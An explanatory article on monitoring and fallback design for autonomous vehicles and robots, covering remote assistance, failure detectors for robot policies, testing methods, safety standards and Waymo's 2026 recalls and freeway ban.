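Before the review was over, the alert had reached people who could act on it, and the cancellation didn't reach all of them. One remedy is to hold an alert until somebody has reviewed it, but a 30-second review would delay the response to a real gun by 30 seconds. Another is to send the cancellation to everyone who received the alert and require each of them to confirm it. Somebody could then spot a missing confirmation at once and telephone the principal.

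In the Cruise accident, too, the car was already moving again when remote staff connected. Developers therefore have to specify what a machine, or the people around it, may do during a review.

### The companies' reply and the law

The companies deny that people secretly drive their vehicles. Waymo stresses that its agents only give advice, which the car can use or reject. In its letter to Markey, it adds that before every software release, engineers check that the car can refuse unsafe paths. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited the programme and found that it followed the industry's own best practice.

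The companies other than Tesla are probably right on the main point. An agent who takes several seconds to reply can't be steering a car through traffic, and a car that loses contact can still pull over. But the agent's influence depends on what the car does with the answer, and in Austin a one-word answer set a stopped car moving. Markey had asked each company to describe incidents in which remote assistance contributed to a crash, disengagement or near miss. Motional replied that it had no such crash or near miss. Waymo treated the information as confidential in its letter of February 17, and the NTSB published the Austin case two weeks later.

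The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. Developers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no general limit on how long a reviewer may take or how many errors they may miss.

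An amendment has postponed the dates when these duties take effect, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, it moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Cars are largely exempt because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, but future rules on AI in cars must take the Act's oversight requirements into account.

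## Robots run by learned policies: predicting failure and asking for help

The robotaxi in Austin could ask whether the vehicle in front of it was a school bus because its software sorts the scene into objects. Many robot arms now run on end-to-end software, which doesn't produce a list of objects. One kind, a vision-language-action model (VLA), is a single neural network that takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, such as "put the lid on the pot", and outputs movements. The network plans a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first part, and the network plans again from new images. Roboticists call any mapping from observations to movements a policy.

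With no detection score to check, a monitor can look for signs of failure, such as a gripper closing beside a lid instead of on it, in the network's internal features, the spread of the movements it proposes, or the robot's progress on the task. Vision-language-action models fail often enough to need such a monitor. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector for these models, reports that leading ones succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time on tasks from their training but only 30 to 60 per cent of the time on new tasks.

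### Which bowl goes in the microwave?

An earlier robot system, KnowNo, dealt with a narrower problem, which was choosing the right step. A language model plans in words, and separate software turns each step into movements. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot that has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The metal bowl could start a fire. KnowNo works like this (the scores are invented):

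1. The language model receives a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives to each letter serves as a confidence score. Suppose the plastic bowl gets 0.50, the metal bowl 0.38 and the other options 0.12 between them.
3. The software keeps every option that reaches a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from 400 scenarios with known answers. If it is 0.20, both bowls stay in the set.
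4. Since more than one option remains, the robot asks a person to choose. If only one had remained, the robot would have gone ahead.

As long as the person answers correctly, the robot misses the right step only when that step is not in the set. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues aimed to keep such misses to 15 per cent of new scenarios:

| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
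|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Adds options until their total confidence reaches a limit | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

A robot that asks for help two times out of three would be tiresome, but it would probably ask less often in an ordinary kitchen, because the researchers deliberately included ambiguous and unsafe requests. When they swapped in a language model that was worse at multiple choice, the help rate rose to 86 per cent, which took more human time, but plan success stayed at 87 per cent.

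The robot's plans were right 87 per cent of the time, but it completed only 76 per cent of tasks because some movements failed. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the description of the scene is correct and that the arm can carry out the chosen step, so it does not cover cases where the robot chooses the right bowl but drops it.

### Learning from successful runs

Recording failures is slow and can break things, and no collection covers every way a robot can fail. In one simulated task, a single policy sometimes dropped a square piece early or late, sometimes left it tilted on its peg in one of several ways, and sometimes never picked it up. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs.

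Its best score comes from a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of that distribution, and the score is the squared distance from the centre. The threshold changes during the run because some stages of a task vary more than others, even in successful runs. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from whole successful runs so that, if conditions don't change, at most a chosen share of new successful runs, say 5 per cent, ever cross it and cause a false alarm. There is no similar limit on missed failures, because the method uses no data from failed runs.

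Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50 per cent. With the best score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because the best score was chosen afterwards, and the real tests used only about 50 runs each.

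### Scattered and inconsistent plans

Critics of out-of-distribution detectors point out that an unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which checks both whether the scene is unfamiliar and whether the policy's plans differ widely from one another. Many policies generate movements partly at random, so FIPER can request several plans for the same image and compare them.

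The comparison has to allow for tasks with more than one good solution. If five of ten plans reach around an obstacle to the left and five to the right, the plans lie far apart but form two groups. FIPER therefore sorts the proposed positions into bins and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread over the bins. Five plans in each of two bins give an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69, while ten plans in ten different bins give ln 10 = 2.30.

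FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the plans are scattered over the last few steps. It needs no failures for training, and only ten successful runs for each of its two real tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Römer and colleagues compared several alarm rules, averaging over these two tasks and three simulated ones:

| Alarm rule | Failures flagged | Successes wrongly flagged | Average time of the flag |
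|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the allowed time |
| Both signals, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both signals clearly helps, but a false-alarm rate of 35 per cent is still high. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the first rule flags about nine of the ten failures and 32 of the 90 successes, so fewer than a quarter of its flags are correct.

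Generating many plans also takes too long for large policies. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses plans the policy has already made. Each new plan overlaps with the part of the previous one that the robot has not yet carried out, and persistent disagreement between the two suggests that the robot may fail. The detector raises an alarm if either this disagreement or the Mahalanobis distance of the network's features is too large.

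Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real tasks with two policies, with about 80 runs for each policy. On a scale where 1 means the detector ranks every failure above every success, it scored 0.93 on a task with cups under one policy and 0.63 on the same task under the other. A good result therefore applies to one combination of policy and task, and developers need to repeat the test when they change either.

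### Training on failures and moving to new tasks

SAFE learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. A small network takes the features from the VLA's last layer as input and learns to give high scores during runs that end in failure. Developers label each run as a success or a failure but don't have to mark when a failed run went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each planning step. Like FAIL-Detect, it uses a threshold that varies over the run and is set using successful runs.

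One real robot arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, succeeding 30 times and failing 30 times at each. The detector was trained on ten of the tasks, and the other three were held back. Its AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, was 87 per cent on the training tasks and 64 per cent on the new ones.

In simulated tests of this kind, a successful run ends early while a failed one continues until time runs out, so a detector that only counted seconds would look perfect. The SAFE tests avoid this problem by comparing all runs of a task after the same elapsed time.

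Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared the 2025 methods on six simulated tasks with the same policy. For the last column, they trained each detector on three tasks and tested it on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations:

| Detector | AUROC, all tasks in training | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 93% | 90% |
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 90% | 63% |
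| FIPER, unfamiliar observations only | 87% | 66% |
| FIPER, scattered plans only | 79% | 84% |

The two scores based on familiarity lose most of their value on new tasks, probably because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well. Scattered plans remain a useful sign of failure. SAFE also holds up much better here than it did on the real arm. The SAFE paper suggests that it did worse on the arm because the real tasks were so varied that their failures had little in common.

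### Progress and the order of steps

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor checks whether the robot is behind schedule. From successful runs, it learns a weighted sum of the policy's internal features that estimates what share of the task remains. The score is

estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where t is the elapsed time and μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task usually takes 20 seconds, 40 per cent of it should remain after 12 seconds. An estimate of 75 per cent gives a score of 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds its threshold. On six real tasks its AUROC was 78 per cent, with no failures in the training data. A slow but sound run can also trigger it. It may miss a robot whose gripper closes on nothing and which then goes through the motions of placing the object on time.

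A rule about the order of steps could catch that robot. With the method in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), developers can write rules such as "once the gripper holds an object, it keeps hold until the object is over the box". They define each condition with reference images instead of training a separate detector for it. A vision network converts the reference images and the current camera frame into feature vectors, and the condition counts as met if the frame's vector is close enough to that of a reference image.

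In the paper's example, the condition is that the robot has not grasped an object, and it is met while the distance to the nearest reference is below 0.409. Over four frames that distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the condition is no longer met in the fourth frame, when the gripper has grasped the object.

On recordings of real robots, the method recognised the stages of a task with an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model from 2024. It got the order of the stages right in four of five recordings, and the fifth contained stages that looked alike. The recordings were demonstrations of tasks, so the test did not measure how many failures the method would catch. Unlike a single failure score, though, a broken rule identifies the step that went wrong.

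### How early the warning comes

A flag can prevent an accident only if it comes before the mistake. The 30 per cent in FIPER's results is measured from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how much time was left before anything went wrong. In the SAFE study, people watched the failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in, and the detector often raised its flag before that point. In one simulated test it flagged 40 per cent of the failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the detector was presumably responding to difficult starting positions.

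The real examples are less encouraging. SAFE flagged one run after the policy had frozen and another after the object had slipped out of the gripper. FAIL-Detect flagged a run when an attempt to fold the towel failed. Such flags help the robot recover, but they come too late to stop it from breaking a glass. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to give earlier warning by predicting the result of a proposed movement before the robot carries it out. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots.

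### What the robot does after a flag

For SAFE, a flag means that the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, add operating with less autonomy, keeping to a restricted area and switching to a more conservative controller. For an arm in a kitchen, the main options have different requirements:

| Response | What it requires | When it fails |
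|---|---|---|
| Pause | A position the arm can hold, and nothing that gets worse with time | The arm is tilting a jug that keeps pouring |
| Set down the load | A firm grip and a clear surface within reach | The cup is already slipping |
| Retry | An undamaged object within reach and a different approach | The egg has broken |
| Call a person | A situation that stays safe until somebody answers | A pan is on a lit burner |

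Pausing is usually the least disruptive response, but stopping at once can be hazardous when a robot is carrying a load. It is often better to set the load down. The policy that just triggered the alarm is a poor choice for this. A simple programmed routine could lower the arm slowly and open the gripper once a force sensor detects contact with the table. The robot would still have to confirm that the table is clear, so it should choose a place to put the object before picking it up, much as Sinha and colleagues' drone kept a landing site within reach.

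A retry helps only if the cause of the failure can change. Gao and colleagues point out that a missed grasp may come from an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grip or a late movement. A new image corrects the position estimate, but an unsuitable grip has to be changed. Suppose a robot fails to grasp 20 per cent of cups. If attempts were independent, a second try would cut the failure rate to 4 per cent. If half of the initial failures involve cups that the policy can never grasp, a second try cuts the rate only to about 11 per cent, and further tries cannot cut it below 10 per cent. The robot should ask a person for help after two or three attempts.

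As with cars, weak evidence can trigger a mild response. FIPER's sensitive threshold could make the robot pause briefly and look again, and its stricter one could make it call for help. Nobody knows yet how many tasks this would save. The studies of SAFE, FAIL-Detect and FIPER measured whether and when the detector raised a flag, and the SAFE runs were carried out without intervention.

### From the laboratory to homes and factories

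The results for these three detectors come from simulation and research robots, not from homes or working factories. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that laboratory tests usually restrict the objects, the workspace, the task length and the people nearby. Even in a laboratory, small changes can make a detector unreliable. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, and in the cleaning task they used a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds from the familiar set-up, several scores flagged almost every run, including successful ones. In simulation, the same kind of threshold had still worked after the researchers moved a camera by 10 centimetres, so the simulated test overstated how well such thresholds handle change.

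Xu and colleagues reply that many successes in the changed conditions were slow and jerky, and perhaps deserved a flag. That is reasonable if a flag leads to a short pause, but less reasonable if someone has to cross the factory to respond. SAFE had a milder form of the problem, with false alarms on new tasks exceeding the chosen limit in three of five sets of tests.

Setting new thresholds on successful runs from the new location improved FAIL-Detect's results, and this is much easier in a factory than in a home. Keeping false alarms to 1 per cent of successful runs requires at least 99 such runs for calibration. A factory robot that repeats a task every minute collects them in under two hours. A household robot that loads the dishwasher once a day needs more than three months, and by then conditions may have changed, for example because the household has bought new plates.

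Checking for missed failures takes even longer, because it requires recorded failures. Under the rule Sinha and colleagues used, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5 per cent requires at least 19 recorded failures. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time needs about 190 runs to produce that many, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time needs about 1,900.

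## Testing the monitor and the fallback

A rule can fail in use even if its monitor detects failures well in recordings. The monitor may raise the flag too late, the fallback may itself cause a crash, or false alarms may stop the machine so often that its operators switch the monitor off. Developers therefore have to test the whole sequence, from the perception error to the machine's final state.

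### Measuring the whole chain

Suppose a developer simulates 200 hours of driving with 50 dangerous errors, meaning perception errors that lead to a crash if the car acts on them. In each one, a car travelling at 50 km/h misses a stationary obstacle that comes into view 40 metres ahead. The monitor flags 40 of the errors. Ten of these flags come too late to prevent a crash. The other 30 come in time, but in three cases a vehicle behind hits the braking car. The monitor also raises 60 false alarms, each of which stops the car, and one of those stops ends in a rear-end crash. Four measures describe this invented result:

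| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of dangerous errors caught | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Time from error to flag | within 1.2 seconds in 30 of 40 cases |
| Needless stops per hour | 60 in 200 hours, or 0.3 |
| Share of flags followed by a safe outcome | 86 of 100, or 86% |

The limit is 1.2 seconds because the car needs 23 of the 40 metres to stop and covers the other 17 in that time. An average time to flag would hide late flags, since a monitor that averages 0.8 seconds can still be late in a quarter of cases.

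The 86 per cent is misleading because most of the flags were false alarms, and a stop with no danger nearby usually ends safely. Another 100 false alarms of the same kind would raise the figure to 92 per cent. Only 27 of the 50 dangerous errors, or 54 per cent, ended safely, so developers should count outcomes per error as well as per flag. They also need to define a safe outcome. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that the share of completed tasks includes successes achieved through unsafe behaviour as well as safe ones. For example, a robotaxi that drove through a construction site to deliver its passenger would count as a success.

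A rate of 0.3 needless stops per hour means one every three hours and twenty minutes for a single car, but 900 an hour for a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road. The share of errors caught is also uncertain, because 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 67 and 89 per cent.

### What each kind of test can show

Fallbacks are harder to test than normal driving, partly because developers have fewer examples of what should happen. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found it easier to obtain test procedures and expected results for a component's normal behaviour than for its abnormal behaviour.

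The cheapest test is to replay sensor data from earlier trips. The recordings contain real glare, dirt and odd vehicles, and developers can use later frames to check earlier ones. If the software clearly detects a parked van at 15 metres but not at 40, developers know it missed the van at 40. But the recording doesn't change when the fallback acts. If the fallback brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, then three seconds after braking began the car would be five metres behind its recorded position, and the images would show the road from the wrong place. Replay also can't show whether the driver behind would have braked.

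Dangerous errors are rare in recordings, so developers also create faults on purpose. They freeze a camera image, delay the radar data by half a second, smear mud on a lens or delete a pedestrian from the object list. They know exactly when each fault began, so they can measure how long the monitor takes to flag it. These tests can't show how often a fault occurs on the road, or how the system copes with one that nobody thought of. They should include faults that can blind both the perception system and the monitor, such as mud on a window their sensors share, because even a small share of such faults makes a good monitor much less effective.

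In simulation, other road users can react to the fallback, and developers can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times with small changes. The results are only as good as the models of sensors and people. They also depend on the scenes programmers create, so tests of a simulated lane closure may miss cone layouts that the programmer didn't expect.

Closed-course tests use real tyres, brakes and sensors, with dummies as pedestrians. Developers can check whether the car stops within the distance they calculated, including when the monitor raises a flag during a lane change. But they can do only a few runs, and those runs cover only situations that someone planned. Even 20 successful stops out of 20 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

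In silent running, a new monitor operates in cars on public roads, and the software records its flags without acting on them. This is the best way to measure false alarms. Showing that they occur less than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours of driving without one, which 100 cars driving ten hours a day can cover in three days. But the cars never carry out the fallback, so the test can't show what happens after a stop. Somebody also has to look for errors the monitor missed, for example by reviewing every case in which a car passed closer to something than planned.

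A software update can invalidate results from all five methods even if it doesn't change the monitor or the fallback, as Waymo's school bus defect showed. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests after each update.

### A monitoring specification

Developers also need to decide in advance what counts as a violation and who has to deal with it. A monitoring specification records this for every assumption on which safety depends. Here are two invented entries:

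| | Visibility | Open lane |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption watched | The car can see 60 metres ahead | The lane ahead is open to traffic |
| Signal | Fading contrast of the lane markings | Cones, closure signs and the road authority's list of planned closures |
| Threshold | Estimate below 60 metres for 0.3 seconds | Any one of these signals |
| Response | Slow to the speed that the visible distance allows | Slow down, stay out of the lane and ask remote assistance |
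| Deadline | Start slowing within 0.5 seconds | Start slowing at least 120 metres before the first cone |
| Responsible person | Engineer in charge of the sensors | Duty manager, who can close the road to the whole fleet |

According to the stopping formula, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay can safely travel at up to 72 km/h if it can see 60 metres ahead. At 105 km/h it needs about 120 metres to stop. At 120 metres, a cone 70 centimetres tall is only about ten pixels high in a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. If the car can't reliably detect a cone at that image size, it has to drive more slowly or use another signal, such as the list of planned closures.

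The assumption is the easiest entry to overlook. A car with clean lenses and perfect visibility can still drive into a closed lane, and its visibility monitor will correctly raise no flag.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that occurs although nothing is broken, for instance because a camera can't see through fog or the software misreads a scene. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and their software. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers have identified them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour:

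| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for pedestrians in clear weather, and tests confirm it | The car loses sight of pedestrians against a low sun, and the developers know it |
| Unknown | Harmless situations that nobody has listed | Dangerous situations that nobody has listed |

Developers have to fix the known unsafe scenarios or keep the vehicle out of them, and search for the unknown ones. They aim to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

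A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate shows roughly how often a fleet will meet types of situation it has not seen before. The chance that the next situation is of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of situations logged. If a fleet has logged 5,000 unusual situations and 40 types have occurred only once, about 0.8 per cent of future unusual situations will be of a new type, or about eight a day if the fleet meets 1,000 unusual situations daily. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it is unreliable when a company enters a new city or starts to use freeways.

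UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case, in which the developer makes claims, such as "the car does not enter closed lanes", and supports each one with an argument and evidence for independent assessors to examine. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the claims. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology or set a maximum crash rate. Suppose a safety case assumes at most one entry into a closed lane per ten million freeway miles. If the fleet enters closed lanes three times in a week, after only a million miles, the claim is probably false, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer has to revise the case.

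ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers a learned component from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. To support a claim about lane closures, a developer might have to show that the training data contain the cones, signs and lighting that the car will meet.

The UN regulation of June 2026 requires many of these practices for a driverless vehicle to be approved in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have a safety management system and a safety case, and the vehicle must pass tests. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so regulators there rely more on recalls and state permits.

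Public evidence on how developers monitor and handle violations is old and thin. The survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, published in 2025, included a question about monitoring autonomous components while they run. But the answers date from April to June 2019, before UL 4600 and the full version of ISO 21448 existed. Of the 129 respondents, 110 continued past the first question, and some of those may have worked only with model-based software engineering, which the survey also covered. The survey is therefore a poor guide to current practice, and the researchers are repeating it.

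### What Waymo's cars perceived

Waymo's recalls provide more recent evidence. US law required the company to describe each defect to NHTSA, and those descriptions show that the cars sometimes perceived the danger and still responded badly.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected the possible hazard, as a downgrading rule requires, but its response was too weak.

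The recall in June followed 13 entries into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on May 18 drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to giving too much priority to other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If a car recognises the cones and drives between them anyway, the fault is in planning, and a perception monitor wouldn't catch it.

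Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16 and began resuming freeway service on June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one, which is an example of the downgrading rules described earlier. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a construction zone. This suggests that such help had been limited, but the company did not say in the filing whether any of the 13 cars had asked for it.

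The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo released another update on November 6, but three days later three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again points to both perception and planning. Neither Wilkins nor *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports whether these cars asked for help.

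At about the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The patrol cars were easy to detect, but the Waymo car's software apparently didn't interpret their movements correctly.

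Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision. A car obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view, Claims Journal reports. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software evidently recognized the signal, but it may have treated the instruction as over once the officer was hidden. If so, it should keep an order to stop in force until somebody cancels it, just as a tracker should keep a record of a pedestrian who walks behind a van. Waymo had finished the update for this defect on November 6.

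### When the system has no doubt

A rule triggered by uncertainty does nothing when the system is confidently wrong. If the software gives a closed lane a score of 0.99 for "open", the car will not slow down or ask for help. The cars in Phoenix may have made this kind of error, or they may have detected the signs with low scores and a cut-off removed those detections. Waymo's filing gives no confidence scores, so it is unclear which happened.

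Tests can also miss confident errors. Suppose 30 per cent of a car's dangerous errors come with high confidence. A monitor that watches only for low confidence can catch at most 70 per cent of the errors. But if developers collect test cases by searching their logs for low confidence scores, the test contains none of the confident errors, and the monitor may appear to catch everything. Developers should start from bad outcomes, such as a car in a closed lane, and then check whether the monitor flagged the error.

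Cars in a fleet that run the same software are likely to make the same confident error, as in the seven entries in the Bay Area on one day. Because the error is shared, operators can limit the harm by closing the stretch of road to the whole fleet after the first car goes wrong. If a car reaches the site every ten minutes and the operators need 25 minutes to notice the error and send the closure, two more cars will enter before the closure takes effect.

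### Limits, reports and suspension

A limit on where or when a car may drive works even if the software reports no uncertainty, because it depends only on the car's position and the current restrictions. After the flood incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flood risk was high. The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, so an accurate list of closures could have kept the cars off those ramps whatever their cameras detected. A list can't include a rolling roadblock that the police set up minutes earlier, which is a reason to exclude freeways altogether until the software can handle one. However, excluding freeways makes trips longer and puts cars on city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians.

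Crash reports are not enough to show when such limits are needed. The 13 entries behind the June recall caused no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and neither did the 11 in the autumn. A count of crashes would miss all 24, and Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways anyway. Even with no collisions in 24 entries, up to 12 per cent of such entries could lead to one if each entry were independent. The true upper bound is higher, because several cars entered on the same day and may have met the same conditions. Regulators therefore need reports of dangerous events in which nobody was hurt.

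Those reports also need prompt review. Waymo's safety committee began discussing the first Phoenix entry on April 20, nine days after it happened and one day after five more cars had made the same mistake. One missed ramp sign may have looked like an isolated error, but if the committee had been required to review every entry within a week, it would have discussed the first one before the other five cars made the same mistake.

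The last resort is to suspend the service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, two days after the three cars entered closed lanes on Highway 101. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited repeated entries into zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

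Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt and calls the recalls standard steps in refining its technology. Hogan doubts that the car at the roadblock would have done much harm, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions, but adds that regulators can't accept even a small chance of a runaway robotaxi. The stronger argument for the ban is that cars kept entering closed lanes after two software updates meant to prevent it. That made further assurances from the company weak evidence that the next update would work.

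The ban will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If incidents were independent and the fleet drove as much as before, two weeks without an incident would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 20 weeks. Waymo can't collect this evidence while its fleet is suspended, so it has to begin with replay, simulation and closed-course trials. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the company already uses closed-course trials and phased road testing when it expands. When Waymo returns to freeways, it could first put a trained driver behind the wheel, who can brake for a row of cones even when the software has classified the lane as open with high confidence.
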